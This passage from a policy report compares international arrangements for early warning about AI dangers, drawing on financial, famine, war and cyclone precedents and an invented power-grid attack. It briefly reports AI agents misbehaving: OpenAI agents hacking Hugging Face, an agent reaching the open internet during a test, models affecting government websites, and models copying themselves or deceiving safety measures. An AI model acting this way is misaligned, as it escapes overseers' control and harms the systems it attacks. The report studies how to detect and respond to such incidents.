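A large membership hurts secrecy more than speed. Suppose each state that receives a warning has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. About 10% of warnings would leak with ten recipients, and about 86% with 193. The 1% is invented, and some governments are far more careful than others, but each new recipient adds some risk.

The same sum applies to unanimous decisions. If each state independently had a 1% chance of objecting to an alert, ten states would agree on nine alerts out of ten, but 193 states would agree on only about one in seven. The true figure could be higher, because allies tend to object together. Still, the sum suggests that a universal forum loses time when its members have to approve an alert. Approval by 193 states might take weeks, even though sending them the alert takes no longer than sending it to ten.

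A universal body could therefore be fast if its members didn't have to vote on each alert, and it could keep secrets if most of them received only part of the information. Both conditions favour pairing it with a small group that sees the evidence.

### The Early Warning Exercise

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), to which nearly every country belongs, has worked on early warning since 2009 with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a smaller body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The G20, a group of large economies, asked the IMF to do this after the 2008 financial crisis. Twice a year, the IMF and FSB present risks to the world economy that are unlikely but would be very damaging. The IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023) explains that the aim is to find weaknesses that could set off a crisis, not to predict one.

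A senior IMF official leads a team from several departments and reports directly to the IMF's second-in-command. The team's draft skips the usual internal review. Zettelmeyer (2018), in *IMF Multilateral Financial Surveillance*, gives this freedom much of the credit for the team's imaginative work. The FSB prepares its half from its members' views and sends it to a committee, whose members can object.

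The audience is the International Monetary and Financial Committee, whose members are ministers and central bank governors. In 2018 they represented 24 constituencies, each of which could send two people. The United States had its own constituency, while one African constituency included more than twenty countries. Robinson (2014) reported in *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis* that about 80 people were in the room, including officials and observers. Nobody took minutes, and only designated lead speakers could see papers beforehand. The IMF's Executive Board, which also represents every member, heard an oral summary about a week before the meeting. Afterward, the FSB sent its presentation to its own members, but the IMF kept its half confidential.

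Zettelmeyer and Robinson, who both wrote for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, admired the content. In April 2013 the IMF's team warned that emerging economies could suffer if the United States mismanaged the end of its easy-money policy. Investors began pulling money out of those economies the next month, although the team had called this a medium-term risk. The team also raised the possibility of a slowdown in China six months before the IMF's main public forecast did. Zettelmeyer lists several such successes, which are evidence that a small team working freely can warn early, but he does not count the warnings that came to nothing, so his list doesn't show how often such a team is right.

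The evaluations were much less favorable about what happened after the meeting. Officials who had not attended rarely learned what was said, in some cases even when their own minister had been there. Ministers who represented several countries did not always inform the other countries. Very few officials could name a policy that the exercise had influenced. Robinson found one central bank governor who had asked for follow-up work and one finance minister who had used an idea from the meeting in a speech. IMF staff believed that some ministers had changed their minds about particular risks, which would be harder to trace.

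The IMF had expected the warnings to spread further. Its *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2010) describes how staff would take the relevant conclusions into their regular talks with each country. *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise*, a paper on the Brookings Institution's website, also concludes that the exercise has fallen short of its potential, partly because the IMF and the Financial Stability Board do not work together as fully as they could. These judgements are several years old, and the exercise may have improved since.

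The secrecy had a purpose. Ministers talk more freely without minutes, though Robinson heard that some were defensive even so, and a leaked warning about a bank can start a run on it. But the organizers relied on busy ministers to relay the message at home. An AI equivalent would need someone whose job is to write a second, less revealing version of the warning and send it to every state within a fixed time. Thurnherr's three tiers of shareable information would be a reasonable guide to what that version should leave out.

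The exercise is a precedent for keeping secrets, but not for acting quickly. Presentations every six months are twice as frequent as the UN panel's annual report, but they would still have been too infrequent to catch the pump flaw.

### The Board's warning about AI

The FSB also gives warnings in public. On 31 August 2026 it published one about AI, in a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. They had received the letter three days earlier, according to *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026). Bailey warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence across the financial system (*FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey, 2026). He called on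 governments to support the safe release and use of models everywhere. *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he also complained that G20 countries lack systems for managing the deployment of advanced models.

Much of Bailey's advice concerned what to do when defences fail. Financial firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). Bailey also wanted firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", according to Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026). Many banks rent computing power from the same few companies, so one successful attack could hit all of them.

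The letter came about six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its breach. That is quick for a body of this kind, and the FSB had promised in October 2025 to recognize new dangers sooner. But the G20's calendar influenced the letter's date at least as much as the danger did, since the ministers were meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, that day.

Bailey could publish his warning because it described a general danger and gave attackers nothing to use. A warning about one flaw in one payment system would have to stay within a smaller group, so it would matter who belongs. The Board brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and keeps in touch with about 70 others through regional groups (FSB, 2026). That leaves out roughly half the world's states, including many of the poorer economies that the IMF described in May as more exposed to AI-driven attacks because they have weaker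 defences and less money (Profit, *IMF warns AI-powered cyberattacks could threaten global financial stability*, 2026).

### Choices that decide the speed

A forum that wants to send timely alerts has to settle several practical questions in advance, starting with whom to call. For cyberattacks, the UN has kept a directory since May 2024 in which governments name a diplomat and a technical expert whom others can reach, and more than 100 states have joined. An AI warning desk could begin with the same people, although it would need other contacts for warnings about a model that helps to make pathogens. An office address works better than a personal one because people go on holiday, but someone has to check it or messages may go unopened, as OpenAI's email to Australia did.

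States also have to decide who may start an alert. Under the nuclear accident convention, only the country where the accident happened has a duty to notify, so it can delay the warning for everyone else. If anyone could send an alert to all 193 states, rivals might use the system to accuse each other, as the United States used its risk reduction centre to accuse Russia in 2016. A workable compromise would let any government, company or researcher send a signal to the desk, but require support from testing offices in two different regions before it became an alert. That would take longer than trusting one office, so the desk could send a notice marked unconfirmed in the meantime.

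Someone then has to approve the wording. A committee of states gives an alert more political weight, but any member can hold it up. An expert secretariat is faster but might embarrass a government that pays its salaries. The FSB's committee has a compromise in which silence counts as consent. With a six-hour deadline, this would add little delay, and a state that disagreed could have its objection printed in the alert but could not block it. The secretariat could send facts and initial protective steps on its own authority and leave political decisions to governments.

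Confidentiality works better with several levels of access than with a single rule. Testers need the full evidence, contact points need the name of the vulnerable device and what to do about it, and the public can learn of the problem once most owners have fixed it. WHO similarly posts some outbreak information on a password-protected site for national contact points before the public sees it. The restrictions at each level should expire on a set date unless someone renews them, because officials rarely face consequences for keeping a secret too long.

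The most specific proposal is for a reporting deadline. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, wants companies to report serious AI safety incidents within about 72 hours (Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026)). Its report, launched in Geneva on 6 July 2026, proposes a global compact limited to cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists what companies might have to report, including stolen model weights (trained parameters), failed biological safeguards, and deception that gets past safety measures, all of which can happen without anyone being hurt.

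The group also wants an international exchange for incident reports. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), it would cover near misses and the findings of red teams, testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses. That would capture much earlier signs than most current laws do. However, the GCSP article does not name a recipient for the 72-hour reports. It also compares the deadline with those for nuclear accidents and health emergencies, which are stricter.

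*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which concerns national security, would give frontier AI developers at most 24 hours to report an incident to their government. A short deadline can be combined with longer ones. EU cybersecurity law requires important companies to send a brief early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. A company lawyer can approve a three-line warning in a day more easily than a ten-page report. The recipient also needs a deadline for acknowledging alerts, since an unacknowledged alert may not have been read. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced such a deadline for their AI channel.

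*The Essential Convergence* (Strategic Foresight Group, 2026) offers one answer to the objection that a universal forum depends on the consent of the United States and China. It argues that countries that buy AI systems can set safety conditions for their own markets, even if they build no frontier models. Brazil and South Africa, for instance, could make prompt reporting a condition of sale. A small country that tried this alone might lose access to the product, so the idea depends on many buyers acting together.

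Drills are the easiest way to find out whether these arrangements work. The IAEA's exercises range from test messages sent to contact points up to a two-day mock accident. More than 75 countries took part in the mock accident that Romania hosted in June 2025. An unannounced message at night reveals a disconnected number more reliably than a questionnaire does, and a government would rather discover the problem in a test than in an emergency.

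Poorer states need staff as well as an address. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one position around the clock takes about five people. If 100 states needed help and each person cost $30,000 a year, an invented but plausible average, the total would be $15 million a year. Most states could spend much less by adding AI to the duties of an existing cyber or disaster office, and small island states could share one. Some would still need money for training and translation. The trust fund that Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want for attending UN talks could also pay for this, if donors agreed. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also suggest that a few countries test new rules together and share the results openly, which would similarly pair a small group with a universal one.

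### A power-grid attack in four arrangements

An invented incident shows how these choices interact. Three weeks after an American company releases a model, its safety team confirms that a customer has used it to write a working attack on a protective relay, a device that cuts the power before a fault can destroy equipment. The company blocks the customer, who keeps the attack code. The clock starts when the team confirms the attack, and the example rests on these assumptions:

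- Power grids in sixty countries use the relay, including the United States, China and twenty members of the EU.
- The customer first attacks a grid on day 12. Repairs take eight days, so grid companies must start by day 4.
- The company tells the US government after two hours, and American testers reproduce the attack by hour 60.
- Everyone answers the telephone, and every arrangement has settled the terms that it lacks today.

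In the bilateral channel, Washington calls Beijing at hour 3 and sends the test result later. In the bloc, the EU gives companies 72 hours to report such a hazard and warns its members a day after the report. Current EU law would not require companies to make this report. In the universal forum, the US government reports after 72 hours, and a committee of states agrees on an alert on day 14.

The paired design links a circle of ten testing offices to a UN secretariat with a contact point in every state. Washington informs the circle at hour 3. Two hours later the secretariat asks all 193 contact points to find out who uses that manufacturer's relays, and on day 3 it sends them the confirmed alert.

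| Arrangement | After 6 hours | After 3 days | After 30 days | Affected countries warned by day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral channel | The United States and China have an unconfirmed warning | Both have the test result | Other countries have learned of the flaw from the attacks | 2 |
| Bloc | Only the US government knows | The EU's AI Office has the company's report | EU members have made repairs; most others have learned from the attacks | 21 |
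| Universal forum with a vote | Only the US government knows | The UN secretariat has the American report | All states have had an alert since day 14 | 1 |
| Paired design | Ten offices have the details; all states know which manufacturer's relays to look for | All states have the confirmed alert and the first steps to take | All states have the repair and a fuller account | 60 |

The last column includes the United States, which knows in every case. The paired design does best largely because the assumptions suit it. But even if a fifth of the affected countries' contact points never opened their messages, 48 countries would still hear in time, more than in any other arrangement.

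The vote delays the alert more than the size of the membership does. If the UN secretariat could send the alert itself within a day of receiving the American report, all sixty countries would receive it by day 4. Even then, the paired design would start the search for the relays sooner and give a much smaller group access to the attack code.

A slow first report would do more harm. If the company took the full 72 hours to tell Washington, the testers would not finish until the middle of day 6. Grid companies would then have to start repairs based on an unconfirmed notice or start too late. A 72-hour limit may be reasonable for a full account of an incident, but a first report that took that long would use up three of the four days available.

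A leak could also spoil the result. The notice at hour 5 goes to 193 governments, and a criminal who saw it would learn which manufacturer's relays to study. The customer might attack early, before anyone had finished repairs. The secretariat could lower this risk by asking about five kinds of equipment at once, so that the notice did not reveal which one was vulnerable. This would give recipients more work, but a list of who owns what equipment would be useful in the next emergency too.

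Finally, the American government might tell nobody, perhaps because an intelligence agency wanted to use the attack itself. The bilateral channel, the universal forum and the paired design would fail, since each depends on that government to pass on what it knows. The bloc would still work, because the company reports to the EU directly. A paired design could copy this by letting companies report to any office in the circle, so that no single government could hold back the warning.

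## Whether warnings lead to action

Even if all sixty governments hear about the faulty relay by day 4, their grid companies still have to repair it. Sceptics of early-warning mechanisms think AI governance fails at this last step. They argue that governments already have more warnings about AI than they act on, and would ignore those from another contact point too.

### The warnings of September 2026

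The sceptics' best evidence comes from the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

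President Trump responded the next day, conceding that guardrails were possible but saying that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). On the day he received Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said AI must always remain under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

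On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

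Amodei and OpenAI's leaders asked for shared limits again on 30 November, eleven weeks after their earlier request. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, sum up the time in between as "no new laws, no real enforcement". Trump had heard the warning within a day from the people who know the models best, so delivering it faster would have changed nothing.

The warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI were general forecasts from companies with a stake in the outcome. Experts told the Associated Press that the two companies also appeared to be seeking public favour and control over their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

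The companies were also slower with specific reports than with general warnings. Amodei met Trump in late September, but Anthropic did not tell US officials until 8 October about incidents in which its models had affected government websites. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes one official as saying, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete. An early-warning mechanism is meant to deliver specific reports like these, and the September episode gives little evidence of how Trump would have treated a verified alert about a particular relay.

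The warnings also had some effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and applauds the White House for agreeing on an incident channel with China. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Eleven weeks is also a short time to pass a law.

### The argument for waiting

Some opponents of early rules think that acting on a speculative danger is itself harmful. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb its fixed costs more easily than small ones. A $5 million audit, for example, would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Sacks had also asked in September why laboratories needed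 the government's permission to slow down (Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). A company that slows down alone may be overtaken by its rivals, and Amodei answers that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

A warning that proves wrong can hurt people if governments go too far in acting on it. In early 1976 a new swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one. The US government vaccinated about 45 million people that autumn, but no pandemic came. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticized officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. Officials could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see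 whether the disease spread.

Amodei accepts part of this argument. He thinks the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

The choice between precaution and reaction, which divided the Athens Roundtable, depends on the same question. Building rules and response capacity from actual incidents works if the early ones are small, as those of summer 2026 were, and people learn from them, but it works badly if the first serious one is irreversible. The Future Society recommends a modest form of precaution, in which companies identify plausible incidents both before and after release and show that they could respond. If a model never escapes, a company that planned for an escape has lost only some staff time, while cancelling the model would have meant losing the product.

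### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

Donors ignored famine forecasters too, even though the forecasters have no product to sell and much better data than AI testers. In August 2010 FEWS NET, a forecasting network funded by the US government, predicted poor rains in East Africa. It soon warned that herders in southern and central Somalia were likely to run severely short of food, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). Third World Resurgence lists further alerts in November, February, March, May and June. In March 2011 the network warned specifically of famine, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012).

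The UN declared a famine in Somalia on 20 July 2011. Substantial funding began to arrive only after the declaration, according to PreventionWeb's *Aid policy*. Australia had given $3 million to a UN fund for Somalia in March, and an evaluation by its foreign ministry, DFAT, later asked whether Australia should have made major commitments before the declaration. The famine killed about 258,000 people, half of them children under five (IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017)). Around half of the deaths came before the declaration, according to Oxfam's *Drought in Africa*.

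The famine declaration was a poor trigger because donors who waited for it would act only once many people were already dying. The UN's definition of famine includes a death rate of at least two people per 10,000 each day, which is 20 deaths a day in a city of 100,000.

Besides funding, ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* lists four other conditions for a timely response: presence, access, operational capacity and legal protection for aid workers. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had driven out many aid agencies. Agencies also risked prosecution under American anti-terrorism law if their food reached the group, and the US government eased the rules only in August 2011. Politics explains much of the remaining delay. A Chatham House study summarized by GSDRC found that governments act early only if they expect a political reward for doing so and a penalty for failing.

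Donors responded sooner to warnings about Somalia in 2017 and 2022, and the UN did not declare a famine in either year. Researchers estimate that the 2022 drought still caused about 43,000 extra deaths.

### Warnings of war

In a 1997 paper for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, Alexander George and Jane Holl described the same gap in diplomacy as the "warning-response problem". They argued that better information does not by itself produce a response. Leaders have reasons to discount a warning that would force a difficult or unpopular decision, and most warnings of war are ambiguous enough to let them. George and Holl advised governments to treat an ambiguous warning as an opportunity to take modest steps, such as gathering more information and preparing options.

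In Rwanda, a warning did not lead to effective action. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, told UN headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsi. Headquarters refused to let him seize the weapons. The genocide began on 7 April, and two weeks later the Security Council voted to cut his force from about 2,500 to 270. Most estimates of the dead range from 500,000 to 800,000.

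The later book *Warning about War* (2020), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, argues that leaders' lack of political will is too simple an explanation for failures to act on warnings. In its account, a warning's success also depends on who sends it and how the recipient regards them. The months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fit this account. From November 2021, American officials shared intelligence about the plan with their allies. Britain believed the warning enough to send anti-tank missiles in January, but French intelligence doubted it, thinking an invasion would be too damaging to Russia to be likely.

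This kind of evidence is also biased, because wars that followed ignored warnings are much easier to find than wars that warnings prevented. In December 1992 the Security Council approved peacekeepers for Macedonia before any fighting had started. The country stayed largely peaceful until after they left in 1999, but nobody can prove that the peacekeepers were the reason.

As in these cases, the people who warn about AI rarely control the response, and those who do have other aims. Anti-terrorism policy hindered food aid in Somalia, much as the race with China hinders limits on AI. But the AI companies that give warnings are also building the systems that create the danger, so they can reduce it themselves, while FEWS NET could not prevent the drought. Voters in rich countries are also exposed to AI risks, so their governments may expect a larger penalty for inaction than donors did over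 Somalia. AI warnings are harder to act on because they leave less time. Donors had eleven months between the first forecast and the declaration, whereas the grid companies in the relay example have four days to start repairs.

### Deciding before the alarm

Aid agencies have responded to failures like the one in Somalia by deciding in advance when and how to act. Before the flood season, an agency, a fund and a government agree on which forecast to use, what threshold will trigger action, what actions to take and who will pay. If the forecast crosses the threshold, the fund releases the money without another debate.

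The UN tried acting on flood forecasts in Bangladesh in July 2020. A forecast about ten days ahead was the signal for agencies to prepare, and a second, about five days ahead, was the signal to act. The UN's emergency fund provided $5.2 million, part of which the World Food Programme used to send about $53 each to some 23,000 households before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) compared recipients with similar households that had not been paid. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later. The agencies had not assigned the payments at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

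Triggers can also fail. During the 2016 drought, Malawi's insurance policy with African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, at first paid nothing. The policy's model was set for a slower-ripening maize than farmers actually grew, and it estimated that about 20,000 people needed help when the true figure was over six million. The insurer corrected the model and paid $8.1 million, months late. A World Bank pandemic bond paid nothing for the Congolese Ebola outbreak of 2018–2020, which killed more than 2,200 people, because its terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country. A trigger therefore needs a human override that can release help early.

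AI has no river gauge, so its triggers would have to rest on events that testers can observe. Here is one possible set.

| Action | Possible trigger | Who can do it | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to infrastructure operators | A credible, unconfirmed report of an attack on their equipment | Cybersecurity agencies and computer emergency teams | Their own governments |
| Retest | An agent leaves its test environment | The developer, or government testers with access | The European Commission; American reviews are voluntary |
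| Patch | Testers reproduce the attack | The maker writes it and each operator installs it | Sector regulators, where national law allows |
| Pause in release | A retest confirms an ability that the safeguards cannot contain | The developer | The European Commission, within the EU; Chinese regulators, whose approval public chatbots need |

The US government can sometimes stop a model too, as it did in 2026 when it took Mythos and Fable 5 out of use for a time. No UN body can order any of the four actions, but a forum of all states could agree on the triggers and leave each government to apply them.

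The right action depends on the source of the danger. In the pump example, the criminals use a different model from the one that revealed the flaw, so pausing the first company's release would not protect the waterworks. Only a notice and a patch would. If a model could help novices make a pathogen, pausing its release would matter most.

The US government already uses such a trigger for software patches. When its cybersecurity agency, CISA, adds a flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting, federal civilian agencies must fix it by a set date, usually within a few weeks. Other organizations can follow the list voluntarily. The security company Bitsight found in 2024 that the typical organization took 174 days to fix a listed flaw, compared with 621 days for an unlisted one. Some of the difference is because listed flaws are more dangerous. The trigger also comes late, since CISA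 can list a flaw only after someone has suffered an attack.

A trigger can also work inside a company. The Future Society recommends "circuit breakers", modelled on the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too far. A circuit breaker would automatically stop a test if an agent reached the open internet without permission. OpenAI had an internal alert in June 2026, but somebody still had to decide to stop the test. Basu cites a New York Times report that the company's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the break-ins.

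Companies have also set thresholds for themselves. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and applied those safeguards to a model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. But a company can rewrite its own rules, and OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Athens participants left open whether a disclosure should have automatic consequences or just add to the evidence. Automatic consequences are harder to evade but give companies a reason not to disclose, so they work better as inexpensive steps, such as a retest, than as fines.

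Where an automatic response is too blunt, a forum can require governments to respond to its warnings. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for financial dangers across the EU, warned eight countries about their housing markets in 2016. Three years later it judged that six of them had still not done enough and sent them formal recommendations, which oblige a government to act or explain publicly why it has not. An AI forum could publish what each government did after an alert, once disclosure was safe. Governments that failed to act would then face some of the political penalty that was missing over Somalia.

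### Red lines as triggers

The Global Call for AI Red Lines offers a starting list of dangers serious enough to trigger action. Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, with the support of more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it. Less than a month remains, and no agreement appears close.

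The campaign's examples of prohibitions include giving AI control of nuclear weapons, building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorization, and releasing AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. A regulator would need something more precise to act on. Governments might agree, for example, that if a model copies itself to a second machine without instructions in any of 20 test runs, its developer must call in outside testers within three days and postpone the release. The trigger has to come before the prohibited outcome, because postponing a release would not stop a model that has already spread across the internet.

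The Future Society, which helped to organize the call, sees incidents as a way to refine the lines. A series of near misses can show that developers are approaching a line, or that governments need a new one for an unforeseen danger. Experience would then shape the rules, which is part of what supporters of a reactive approach want. This would not satisfy a government that rejects international controls altogether, as the United States has.

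### Preparing without a forecast

Governments can also prepare for dangers that nobody predicts in time. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a 2026 guide written by three researchers with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila, advises governments to put resilience ahead of prediction and to keep the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves.

This kind of preparation can work without any warning. On 23 December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand and restored the supply within about six hours. They could do this without knowing who had attacked them or how, because they had manual switches and people who could use them. The same preparation would help if the attacker were an AI agent.

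Preparation also affects when a warning desk should send an alert. Under the alert rule, if missing a danger does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the desk should send an alert once the probability of danger reaches 1%. If manual controls and spare parts reduce the harm from a miss by four-fifths, the threshold rises to almost 5%. The desk can then wait for better evidence and will send fewer false alarms.

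Bangladesh's experience with cyclones suggests that preparation complements warning rather than replacing it. A cyclone in November 1970 killed at least 300,000 people. A later survey found that about 90% of people in the area had known a storm was coming, but only about 1% had taken refuge in strong buildings, which were scarce. The country later built shelters and trained volunteers to spread warnings and help people reach them. When a storm of similar strength struck in 2007, it killed about 3,400 people. Better forecasts and roads also helped, but people still needed warnings to know when to go to the shelters.

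General preparation reduces some AI risks less than others. A country can keep spare hospital beds and learn to make vaccines quickly, but it cannot vaccinate people against a pathogen that nobody has designed yet. It would still need a warning before a company releases a model that could help design one.
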